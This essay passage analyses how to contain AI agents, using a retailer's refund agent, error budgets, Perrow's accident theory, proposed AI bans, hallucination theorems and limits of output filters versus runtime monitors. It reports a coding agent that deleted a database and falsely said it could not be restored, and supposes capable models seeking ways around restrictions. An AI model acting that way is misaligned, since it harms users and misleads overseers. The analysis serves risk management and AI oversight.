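Several of these limits depend on how soon staff stop the agent, so the retailer needs ways to notice problems. Software can raise an alarm when payments rise far above the usual 8,300 euros an hour. David C recommends recording failed attempts to use a tool, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and the failures may reveal the attack early.

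Slow errors need a different check, such as a random audit. Suppose clerks audit 100 randomly chosen refunds a day and raise an alarm if they find three or more errors. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, they will raise a false alarm on about 1.4% of days, or once in ten weeks. If the error rate rises to 5%, they have an 88% chance of raising the alarm each day. The retailer would lose about 11,000 euros on average before it noticed, instead of 300,000 in a month. The audits cost about 2,500 euros a month, compared with 83,000 to check every refund. This calculation assumes that clerks recognise every wrong refund they audit, but they may miss some if a customer lies convincingly.

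Staff should be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, so they need a switch that cancels its permission to pay, not a message asking it to stop. They may hesitate to use the switch because it disrupts refunds. The agent handles over 3,300 refunds a day, and even if a clerk could do one in two minutes, the retailer would need 14 clerks working eight hours each to keep up. It would probably process only urgent refunds and let ordinary ones wait, so each false alarm would delay some customers' refunds by a day.

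After staff stop an agent, they repair the damage, and they can prepare much of this work in advance. Avinash Rajeev of the accounting firm PwC advises companies to give critical tasks, such as updating a database, to a fixed script that an agent can start but not change. The script does the same thing every time and can write an "undo file" that records the original state. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent, so that a company can go back to one known to work.

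Staff should practise recovery and have their own instructions for it, because the agent may be wrong about recovery too. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit told a user that a database it had deleted could not be restored, although it could. The limits of containment are also clearest in repair. The retailer can restore a record and ask customers to return money, but some will keep it, and nobody can make a leaked address private again.

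### The refund agent's worst case, before and after

How much the payment limits help depends on how long the fault runs. In the table, a fault starts just after the morning refill, and each column adds one measure to those on its left.

| Time until staff stop the agent | No measures | Daily account | Hourly cap added | Four-hour delay added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | €2,000,000 | €200,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
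| 10 hours | €2,000,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €120,000 |
| 3 days | €2,000,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |

The hourly cap and the delay are very effective if someone is watching, but useless after three days if nobody is. The bottom row also has a simple remedy. Before refilling the account each morning, staff could compare the previous day's payments with the goods returned to the warehouse, and leave the account empty if the two don't match. The loss from a large fault would then stop at 200,000 euros even if every automatic alarm failed.

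The retailer can now work out its worst case for a fault that runs for a full day.

| What the agent can reach | Worst case before | Worst case after |
|---|---|---|
| Payment account | €2,000,000 | €200,000 |
| Order database | €500,000 | €0, because the agent can no longer edit it |
| Customer records | 800,000 customers | 12,000 customers |

The possible financial loss falls from 2.5 million euros to 200,000, but only while the barriers stay in place. If an engineer gives the agent access to the order database again for a quick repair and forgets to remove it, the possible loss rises by 500,000 euros, or perhaps by 50,000 if the backups work and staff restore them within half a day.

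These steps do little about everyday errors. Only the clerks' check on large refunds and the rule about where the money goes affect them.

### Error budgets for ordinary failures

Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a method for handling errors that are frequent but do little harm individually. Google does not try to make its online services perfectly reliable, because one more step of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before. Users also rarely notice the difference, because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. A team therefore chooses a reliability target below 100% and treats the remainder as an error budget. A service with a target of 99.99% that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet its target.

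The budget settles disagreements between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the engineers responsible for reliability, who know that each release may break something. The team can take risks while some of the budget remains, and focuses on stability when it runs low. Google also uses the targets to decide when preventing failures is worth the cost. If a service earns 1 million dollars and every request is worth the same, raising the target from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.09% of revenue, or 900 dollars, so the team should spend no more than that on the improvement.

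A budget of 500 errors a month would be too low for the refund agent, which makes 500 on average and would exceed the budget in nearly half of all months by chance alone. A budget of 600 is more than four standard deviations above the average, so a month with more than 600 errors almost certainly means something has changed. If the error rate rose to 5%, the agent would use up that budget in under four days.

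Google's servers usually record failed requests automatically, but the retailer needs someone to judge whether a refund was wrong. If clerks audit 100 refunds a day, they would expect to find 15 errors among the 3,000 they check in a month. They could easily find 11 or 19 by chance, which would suggest about 370 or 630 errors overall. The audits can therefore reveal a tenfold rise within a day or two but cannot reliably distinguish a month with 500 errors from one with 600. The retailer would have to audit more refunds or accept an error budget it can measure only roughly.

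Counting errors also treats them all alike, which Google's engineers warn about. They compare two faults in a contacts app. One sometimes fails to show profile pictures, and the other shows one user's private contacts to someone else. The two might cause the same number of errors, but the engineers would shut down the whole service until they had fixed the second. The retailer could keep its budget in euros, which would at least give a large wrong refund more weight than a small one. But any budget tolerates errors up to a limit, so it suits only errors that the retailer is prepared to see every month.

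### Treating failure as certain

For rare and severe failures, medical-device makers have used a blunter method. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical-device software, told manufacturers to assume a 100% probability for any software failure that could lead to a hazard, on the grounds that there was no agreed way to estimate the probability with traditional statistics.

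The Johner Institute, which advises medical-device makers, calls that requirement highly problematic. Suppose a program recommends drug doses, staff overlook a wrong dose one time in ten, and a wrong dose harms one patient in five. If the program were always wrong, it would harm 2% of patients, and no manufacturer could sell it. But a single successful test proves that the program is not always wrong. The institute notes that the probability of user error is also hard to estimate, yet nobody assumes that users always make mistakes. For carefully developed and tested software, it considers it reasonable to assume a failure probability of 1% or less per use case, which would reduce the harm in this example to at most 0.02% of patients. That rule of thumb comes from conventional software, and a retailer has no good reason to apply it to a language model.

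A 2015 amendment narrowed the assumption. Manufacturers must still set the probability of failure to 1 when they assign software to a safety class, but they may use realistic estimates when they assess its risks. The amended version is still current, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the second edition was in draft and might not appear until 2029.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) lets a manufacturer do less work on preventing software errors if it contains them better. Software is classified by the worst harm it could contribute to after allowing for protective measures outside it. It goes in class C if an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury remains, class B if the remaining risk is of a lesser injury, and class A if no unacceptable risk remains. The software in a drug pump might belong in class C because it could give a fatal dose. If the manufacturer adds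 a valve that physically cannot pass a dangerous amount, it may be able to move the software to class A or B. It then has fewer duties, since only class C requires a detailed design for every unit of the software.

The same assumption is useful for the refund agent, though it is not a forecast. Without barriers, faulty batches add *q* × 2,000,000 euros to the expected monthly loss, where *q* is their unknown monthly probability. If faulty batches occur between once a century and once a year, they add between about 1,700 and 167,000 euros a month, which is too wide a range for the retailer to plan with. With the barriers in place, a large fault costs at most 200,000 euros, and the range shrinks to between about 170 and 17,000. The retailer still doesn't know *q*, but the range of expected losses is a tenth as wide. This is the best argument for containment where nobody can estimate how often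 a failure will happen.

The case for containment is stronger for some AI systems than for others. The Johner Institute points out that external measures don't work for standalone software, and a chatbot that gives medical advice is close to that case. Its errors reach people through what they read and decide, with no payment system or valve in between where an engineer could set a limit. An agent that acts through tools has many places where an engineer could set one.

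Assuming that failure is certain also lets the retailer test its plan before starting. The retailer asks whether it could accept the agent one day wrongly paying out 200,000 euros and exposing 12,000 customers. If it could not, and no further barrier would help, David C advises that the job may not suit a language model.

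## The case for withholding systems whose worst errors cannot be contained

If the retailer decides it could not survive the most damage its agent could do in a day, it can have clerks pay the refunds again. Advocates of withholding apply the same test to whole technologies. Their argument is strongest for harm that is both irreparable and unlimited. An agent that leaks 12,000 customers' addresses does irreparable harm, but the harm is limited.

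### Accidents that follow from the design

The best-known theory behind this view comes from sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow studied the Three Mile Island accident, found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science, and set out to create one.

The accident began with a minor fault in the equipment that carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so no water got through. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had shut, but it only showed whether the valve had received the signal to shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

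Each of these failures was small, and Perrow blamed their combination on two properties of the plant. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It has tight coupling when steps follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Designers cannot check every combination of parts in advance, since even a plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he accepted that they are rare.

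A system is prone to such accidents only if it is both complex and tightly coupled. The chart in Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* places nuclear plants, chemical plants and space missions in this category. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. Dams are tightly coupled but simple enough for engineers to foresee how they might fail.

Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would solve the problem, because each device adds parts that can interact with the others. Engineers had added metal plates to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure, but in 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also saw a conflict in how companies should run such plants. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises in a complex system, but they have to follow strict orders in a tightly coupled one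 because there is no time to improvise.

Perrow's argument generalises from cases, so it does not prove that any particular plant will have an accident. Researchers at Berkeley later studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which do dangerous work at high speed with very few serious accidents. They credited training and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become less complex and less tightly coupled over time. If engineers can change these properties, they may only need to redesign a dangerous system.

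### Tolerate, restrict or abandon

Perrow did not want to ban every system that was complex and tightly coupled. He weighed how many people an accident could kill against how costly it would be to do without the technology, and he sorted technologies into three groups:

- Society should tolerate chemical plants, aircraft, air traffic control, mining and cars, and improve them with modest effort.
- It should restrict marine transport and genetic engineering, which it could hardly do without or which promised large benefits.
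- It should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because their inevitable risks outweighed any reasonable benefit.

Nuclear power shows how much this sorting depends on which harms the analyst counts. A *Book Review* hosted by Ohio University points out that Perrow left out the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they come from normal operation, not accidents. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has. A country that replaced its reactors with coal would trade the risk of a rare disaster for a steady loss of life. Anyone who proposes to withhold an AI system should therefore say what people would use instead and what harm that would do.

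### How a small yearly chance adds up

A rare disaster becomes much more likely when a system runs for a long time. If the chance of ruin is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one ruin in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system has a 0.1% chance each year of making an error that cannot be contained, the chance of at least one such error over a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over a thousand years it is 63%. With ten such systems, the chance reaches 63% within one century if they fail independently. To keep the chance for a single system below 1% over a century, its operators would have to reduce the yearly chance to about 0.01%.

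The calculation assumes that the yearly chance never changes. If engineers learned enough to halve it every ten years, starting from 0.1%, the total over a century would be only about 2%, and it would barely rise after that. A short period of high risk is therefore very different from a small permanent risk. People who disagree about withholding AI often disagree about which of the two to expect.

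Starting a system two months later cuts the 9.5% chance by less than 0.02 percentage points if nothing else changes. The delay is worthwhile mainly if people use it to reduce the yearly chance.

### When the average loss has no limit

A normal business plan relies heavily on average losses. This was easy to do for the retailer's faulty batch, which could cost at most 2 million euros. But an average can mislead badly if larger losses are always possible. Suppose that a company's losses follow the pattern below, in which a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer.

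| Size of loss | Happens on average once in | Adds to the average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 1 year | €1 million |
| €10 million | 10 years | €1 million |
| €100 million | 100 years | €1 million |
| €1 billion | 1,000 years | €1 million |

Each further row adds a million euros to the average, which has no finite value if the pattern continues without end. A company with ten years of records might well have seen only losses from the first two rows and estimated its average loss at about 2 million euros a year. If a loss ten times larger were instead a hundred times rarer, the average would settle at about 1.1 million. A barrier that capped every loss at 100 million would give the first pattern a finite average of about 3.1 million. Containment works well here, but only if the barrier holds against the largest losses.

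Judging a risk by its average loss also assumes that someone survives the bad outcomes to benefit from the good ones. An insurer that covers 1,000 retailers can charge each one the average loss and survive when a few go bankrupt. A bankrupt retailer gets no benefit from the others' good years, and if the loss is the end of humanity, nobody else can absorb it.

Suppose an AI system brings benefits worth 1 billion euros a year and has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. On average, its benefits outweigh its harm only if the catastrophe would cost less than 1 trillion euros. If nobody knows whether the cost has an upper limit, we cannot use this calculation to decide whether the system is worth running.

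This argument would justify forbidding nearly everything if the mere possibility of unlimited harm were enough. Almost any technology might conceivably contribute to an unlimited disaster, and so might a ban, if the banned system would have helped to stop a pandemic. Advocates of withholding therefore need to show a plausible path from an error to unlimited harm.

### From power stations to AI

Some researchers see Perrow's two properties in AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes AI as a complex system in which small failures can spread. Many companies build on the same few models, so a minor defect in one model can appear in thousands of products. If companies also connect those products to power or water systems, a failure can pass from one network to another. Kolt and his co-authors expect less severe risks from AI that operates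 in a closed setting with few connections.

The retailer's four-hour delay on refunds loosens the coupling, and removing the agent's access to the order database makes the system less complex. By Perrow's reasoning, the refund agent therefore belongs with the technologies to tolerate and improve. He would have had more reason to restrict an AI system whose operators could not slow it down or disconnect it.

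Kolt and colleagues also give a reason to act before anyone understands the harm. Border closures work best at the start of an epidemic, when officials know least about the disease. By the time they know more, it may have spread too far for closures to work. The same could happen with an AI system that spreads quickly, although a regulator who acts early will sometimes stop a harmless system. Kolt and colleagues recommend thresholds suited to complex systems for deciding when to intervene.

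### Proposals to block or ban AI systems

Some AI companies have already accepted that some risks are intolerable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which are a form of what engineers call a risk acceptance criterion.

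Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to give governments a say as well. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, he called for an agency that could block or withdraw models after tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He compared it to aircraft inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines wider legislation. In it, he argues that the risks of AI can never reach zero but that good choices can make them very small, and he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable".

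*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces a passage proposing that the government be able to block a model's release, its use inside the company, or its training if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure. A separate passage proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow development but not forbid any model.

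Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports both measures but considers them too weak. In his group's model, the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which he estimates would cause a delay of about two weeks if it continued. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* describes another voluntary step, a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China.

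Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei proposes only to slow down slightly. The comparison assumes a cliff is nearby, which is the point in dispute.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and forbid any system with a listed "precursor" trait, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, after which companies would need the department's approval to deploy such systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In Roll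 Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar explains that the bill would not pause all AI. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

The ban's reach depends on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The later wording is narrower because a system can match people at many tasks without surpassing them in most domains.

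The list of precursor traits is much broader. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that one listed trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors say current models can automate such research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

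| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A company's own model, if its risk stays above the company's threshold | The company |
| Amodei's blocking power | Training, internal use or release of a particular model | The government, case by case |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger new model to improve later models, for 60 to 90 days at first | Lawmakers, with an agency able to extend it |
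| The Act's bans | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait | Congress, through the definitions |
| The Act's pause | Development of advanced AI until safety rules exist | Congress, then the new department |

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic reply to this kind of caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, from resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought anticipation was sensible when people know which danger is coming and what to do about it. But they usually know neither, and money they spend on the wrong danger is not available for the one that arrives.

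Wildavsky objected above all to requiring people to prove something safe before they may try it. People discover many dangers only by trying things, so this rule also stops them from learning how to be safe. New technologies remove old dangers as well as adding new ones. A regulator who blocks a drug protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die of the disease it would have cured. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) makes a similar case against the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families.

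Wildavsky and Perrow both thought that extra safety devices can make a nuclear plant more dangerous. Perrow took this as a reason to give up nuclear plants, while Wildavsky took it as a reason to distrust attempts to prevent every error. The Three Mile Island accident gives some support to both. It surprised the plant's operators, as Perrow's theory would predict. But the containment building held back most of the radioactive material, and the industry improved its training afterwards, much as Wildavsky would have hoped.

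Trial and error can lower the yearly chance of ruin, but only if people survive the errors and notice them. Engineers can learn a great deal about larger failures from small ones and near misses. They learn less if the worst failure has a different cause, and they cannot learn from the worst failure itself if nobody survives it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Wildavsky. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually and that policy should aim mainly at resilience. They develop this position with Rishi Bommasani in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). The three expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.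 They urge society to reform its institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about the pace, people will have time to notice many errors and repair the damage. If AI systems could do irreparable harm within days, society would have to build resilience beforehand, and even that might not be enough.

### Who may decide that the worst case has a limit

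Both sides could accept the arithmetic of repeated exposure and still disagree about AI, because they differ on whether its worst error has a limit. Some systems have a limit that anyone can check. The refund agent cannot pay out more than the account holds, and a dam cannot release more water than the reservoir behind it. Nobody can point to a similar limit for a highly capable model that writes software, persuades people and acts across open networks. Its developers can restrict what it reaches, but only to the extent that they can enforce the restrictions on a system that may look for ways around them.

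People disagree about who should decide whether to withhold a system. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. A company also earns money by continuing. Casar objects that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on companies' own risk tolerance.

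Government reviewers would have less to gain from a favourable answer, but they would depend heavily on what the companies tell them. thezvi suspects that a determined company could get around any requirement for risk reports. Lifland expects judgements to be contested under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is still weak, but he prefers the government's judgement to the companies'.

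The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, sees a problem with leaving the matter to risk regulators, because they usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it and seldom start by asking whether people should. They can also present a policy choice as a technical one. An agency could report, for example, that a model's risk is "acceptable" without making clear that someone had to choose how much risk other people should bear.

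Perrow thought the public was entitled to a say, and he defended people's dread of unfamiliar disasters against experts who compared technologies by counting deaths. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have similarly endorsed prohibiting superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill from the U.S. Senate (2026) quotes this condition. Wildavsky would have distrusted any single body with the power to forbid a trial, since its mistakes would apply to everyone. But a developer that goes ahead with a system capable of unlimited harm also decides for everyone, including people who never agreed to the trial.

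## Whether AI error rates have a minimum above zero

Advocates of containment and of withholding both assume that AI systems will keep making errors. If developers could eliminate errors, the retailer would need no spending cap, and a regulator would have less reason to block a model. Several research groups have tried to prove that this is impossible, mostly for hallucinations, which in this research means plausible but false statements. Their theorems are correct, but each applies to fewer systems than people often assume.

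### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a huge collection of text until it predicts such text well, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model, for instance to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that good pretraining implies a lower limit on hallucination.

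The limit applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability.

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a rule. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. A method due to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear exactly once to estimate how often the next item will be new. Here, about 20% of birthday statements in fresh text would concern birthdays missing from the training text. A calibrated model therefore has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays outside its training data. Nothing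 in that data shows which of them are true, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

In the simplest version of the result, with at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false ones) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82%, which leaves no useful limit. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a sharper version that does cover birthdays. In the example above, a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, and a calibrated model exists that gets no more than about 20.1% wrong. The share of facts seen once is therefore a very good estimate of the lowest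 error rate for such a model.

Kalai and Vempala assumed that the training text contains only true statements and that the world does not change. Real models probably do worse because neither assumption holds in practice. They also assumed that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Models can do better when some unseen statements are more likely than others. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly state a lunch it never read about.

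The proof gives no reason for errors on facts that training text repeats, such as the titles of published books, or on facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Models do get these wrong, but Kalai and Vempala think better designs or training methods may fix that. They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

### Why a finished product can escape the limit

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They compared producing a correct statement with the easier task of recognising one. Their analysis uses the model's own probabilities to classify statements as true or false, from an equal mix of both. If 10% are classified wrongly, a calibrated base model will produce errors at least about 20% of the time, provided that each question has many more wrong answers than right ones.

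Some AI errors come from a weak model, not from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. A later model may therefore overcome an earlier model's limit.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise answers "I don't know". The system is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants correct answers. Post-training already makes models less well calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

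Giving up calibration is not enough by itself, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied models that give some probability to statements outside their training data, which they call innovation. If all the training data are true, a model can only hallucinate by innovating. Das and Srivastava proved that the reverse nearly holds as well. Let *K* be the largest possible number of true statements and *U* the number of statements missing from the training data. A model that innovates at all also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − *K*/*U*. For any δ between *K*/*U* and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

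hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ*U*)).

With a million true statements, a billion missing ones and δ = 5%, a model that innovates in 10% of its output very probably hallucinates in at least 9.8% of it. More training data will not help unless the model also innovates less.

This is close to an exact description of when hallucination occurs, but it again assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models, which choose each word based on at most the previous six, on 2,350 customer reviews. They found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that human and AI judges rejected as reviews. Such models can hardly reason, so the experiment is weak evidence about current ones. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination even if the model continues to innovate.

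The refund agent is closer to the lookup system than to a base model, because it can read what a customer paid from the order instead of relying on memory. It can still misread the order or accept a false claim that a parcel was lost, but these theorems set no minimum rate for such errors.

### Errors on infinitely many questions

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that no language model can learn every computable function, meaning every rule that some computer program could follow. Any model that people use as a general problem solver will therefore be wrong somewhere. This broader result does not depend on calibration or missing facts.

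The proof works by choosing the correct answers so that every model gets questions wrong. In a simplified version, we put all possible models in a numbered list. For question 1, we choose a correct answer that model 1 does not give. For question 2, we choose one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Each model then gets the question with its own number wrong, along with every later question. The list includes a model that always replies "I don't know", so even that reply counts as an error in this proof.

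No one has shown that the answers to real questions follow a pattern that forces a model to err on infinitely many of them. Even if they did, those errors could be extremely rare. Suppose half of the questions users ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 characters fails on infinitely many questions, but users would ask one of those only about once in a million questions.

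In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved that, with enough correct training data drawn from the same kinds of questions that users later ask, some training method can bring the probability of error as close to zero as the developer likes. Errors may still remain on infinitely many questions. Suzuki and colleagues attribute troublesome hallucinations in practice to the data or the training method, not to the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

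The theorem by Suzuki and colleagues is also remote from practice. The training method in the proof memorises the right answers to short questions and returns a blank for everything else. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data needed can be huge. They proved that logic sets no minimum error rate above zero, but not that any developer can get close to zero.

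### When it pays to say "I don't know"

A model that is allowed to abstain can avoid many errors, but most tests discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model loses nothing by guessing on those nine, so developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess.

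The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that a model should have before it answers. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.)

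Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and would have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. When they don't know an answer, one guesses and the other abstains.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 | −12 |
| Abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

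Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model that makes 28 errors scores higher than the one that makes none. The models differ only in when they choose to answer, so part of an AI system's error rate comes from how its developers score answers.

The retailer can use its own costs to decide which refunds the agent should pass to a clerk. A wrong refund costs 60 euros on average, and two minutes of a clerk's time costs about 83 cents. If clerks always decide correctly, the agent should pass on any refund where its chance of error is above 0.83/60, or about 1.4%. Suppose clerks then receive 10% of refunds, and these include 80% of the agent's errors. The clerks cost about 8,300 euros a month and prevent 24,000 euros in losses. The agent's own error rate, counted over all 100,000 refunds, falls from 0.5% to 0.1%.

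The gain depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors and it passed a random 10% of refunds to clerks, they would prevent only 3,000 euros of losses at the same cost. Post-training reduces hallucination but can also make a model's stated confidence less accurate. A customer's convincing lie may also make the agent confident in a wrong decision.

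### Filters that cannot be perfect and monitors that can

Companies can put a filter after a model to block forbidden output and pass the rest, rather than rely on the model to hold back its own errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if the model could produce any finite piece of text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether a given output breaks the policy.

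A ban on a list of phrases is decidable because software can search for them, but a ban on every false statement of arithmetic, or on programs that would delete a database, is undecidable. For example, a program might delete the database only after finishing a long calculation. To classify that program correctly from its text, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Every filter for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and one that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

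Monitoring a program as it runs is easier than predicting what it will do. A monitor can wait until the program tries to delete a database, then stop it. Amer and colleagues proved that such a monitor can perfectly enforce a rule against particular actions, such as a ban on sending email, if it observes every action and can stop each one in time. It cannot perfectly enforce a ban on sending text whose content breaks an undecidable rule, as with a ban on emailing any program that would do harm.

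This is good theoretical support for controlling what agents do instead of judging what they write. The retailer's payment software can exactly enforce a rule that no refund exceeds the price of the order, because the rule concerns a single payment that the software can inspect and refuse. It cannot exactly enforce a rule against paying dishonest customers, because it lacks information about the customer. Better evidence could reduce these errors, which don't result from undecidability.

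Amer and colleagues note that they did not prove any minimum average error. For any pattern of use, someone could in principle take a finite list of outputs that covers, say, 99.99% of cases, write down the right verdict for each, and block everything else. That filter would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block less than 0.01% of outputs. However, no single method can produce such lists for an undecidable policy. The theorem also does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because such a model has only finitely many possible outputs. A perfect filter for it must exist, though perhaps nobody can find it or has the resources to build it.

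A low average error rate also gives little protection against someone who searches for the filter's mistakes. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and 1% of the attackers' requests result in a forbidden payment. If the retailer receives 100,000 requests a month, it can expect one successful attack in that time, however well the filter handles honest customers. Amer and colleagues therefore want policies to state a tolerated error rate, along with the assumed use and attacker.

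### Measured rates and how testers score them

If theorems put no minimum on the error rate of a finished product, the next best evidence is how often current products fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions across many subjects, marks each answer right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The other 25.8% includes any abstentions as well as wrong answers, so the error rate is at most 25.8%. In January 2025, the test's makers had reported that every model they tried scored below 10%. Tools may explain part of the improvement, but the failure rate fell so far in under two years that it could not have been close to a fixed minimum in January 2025.

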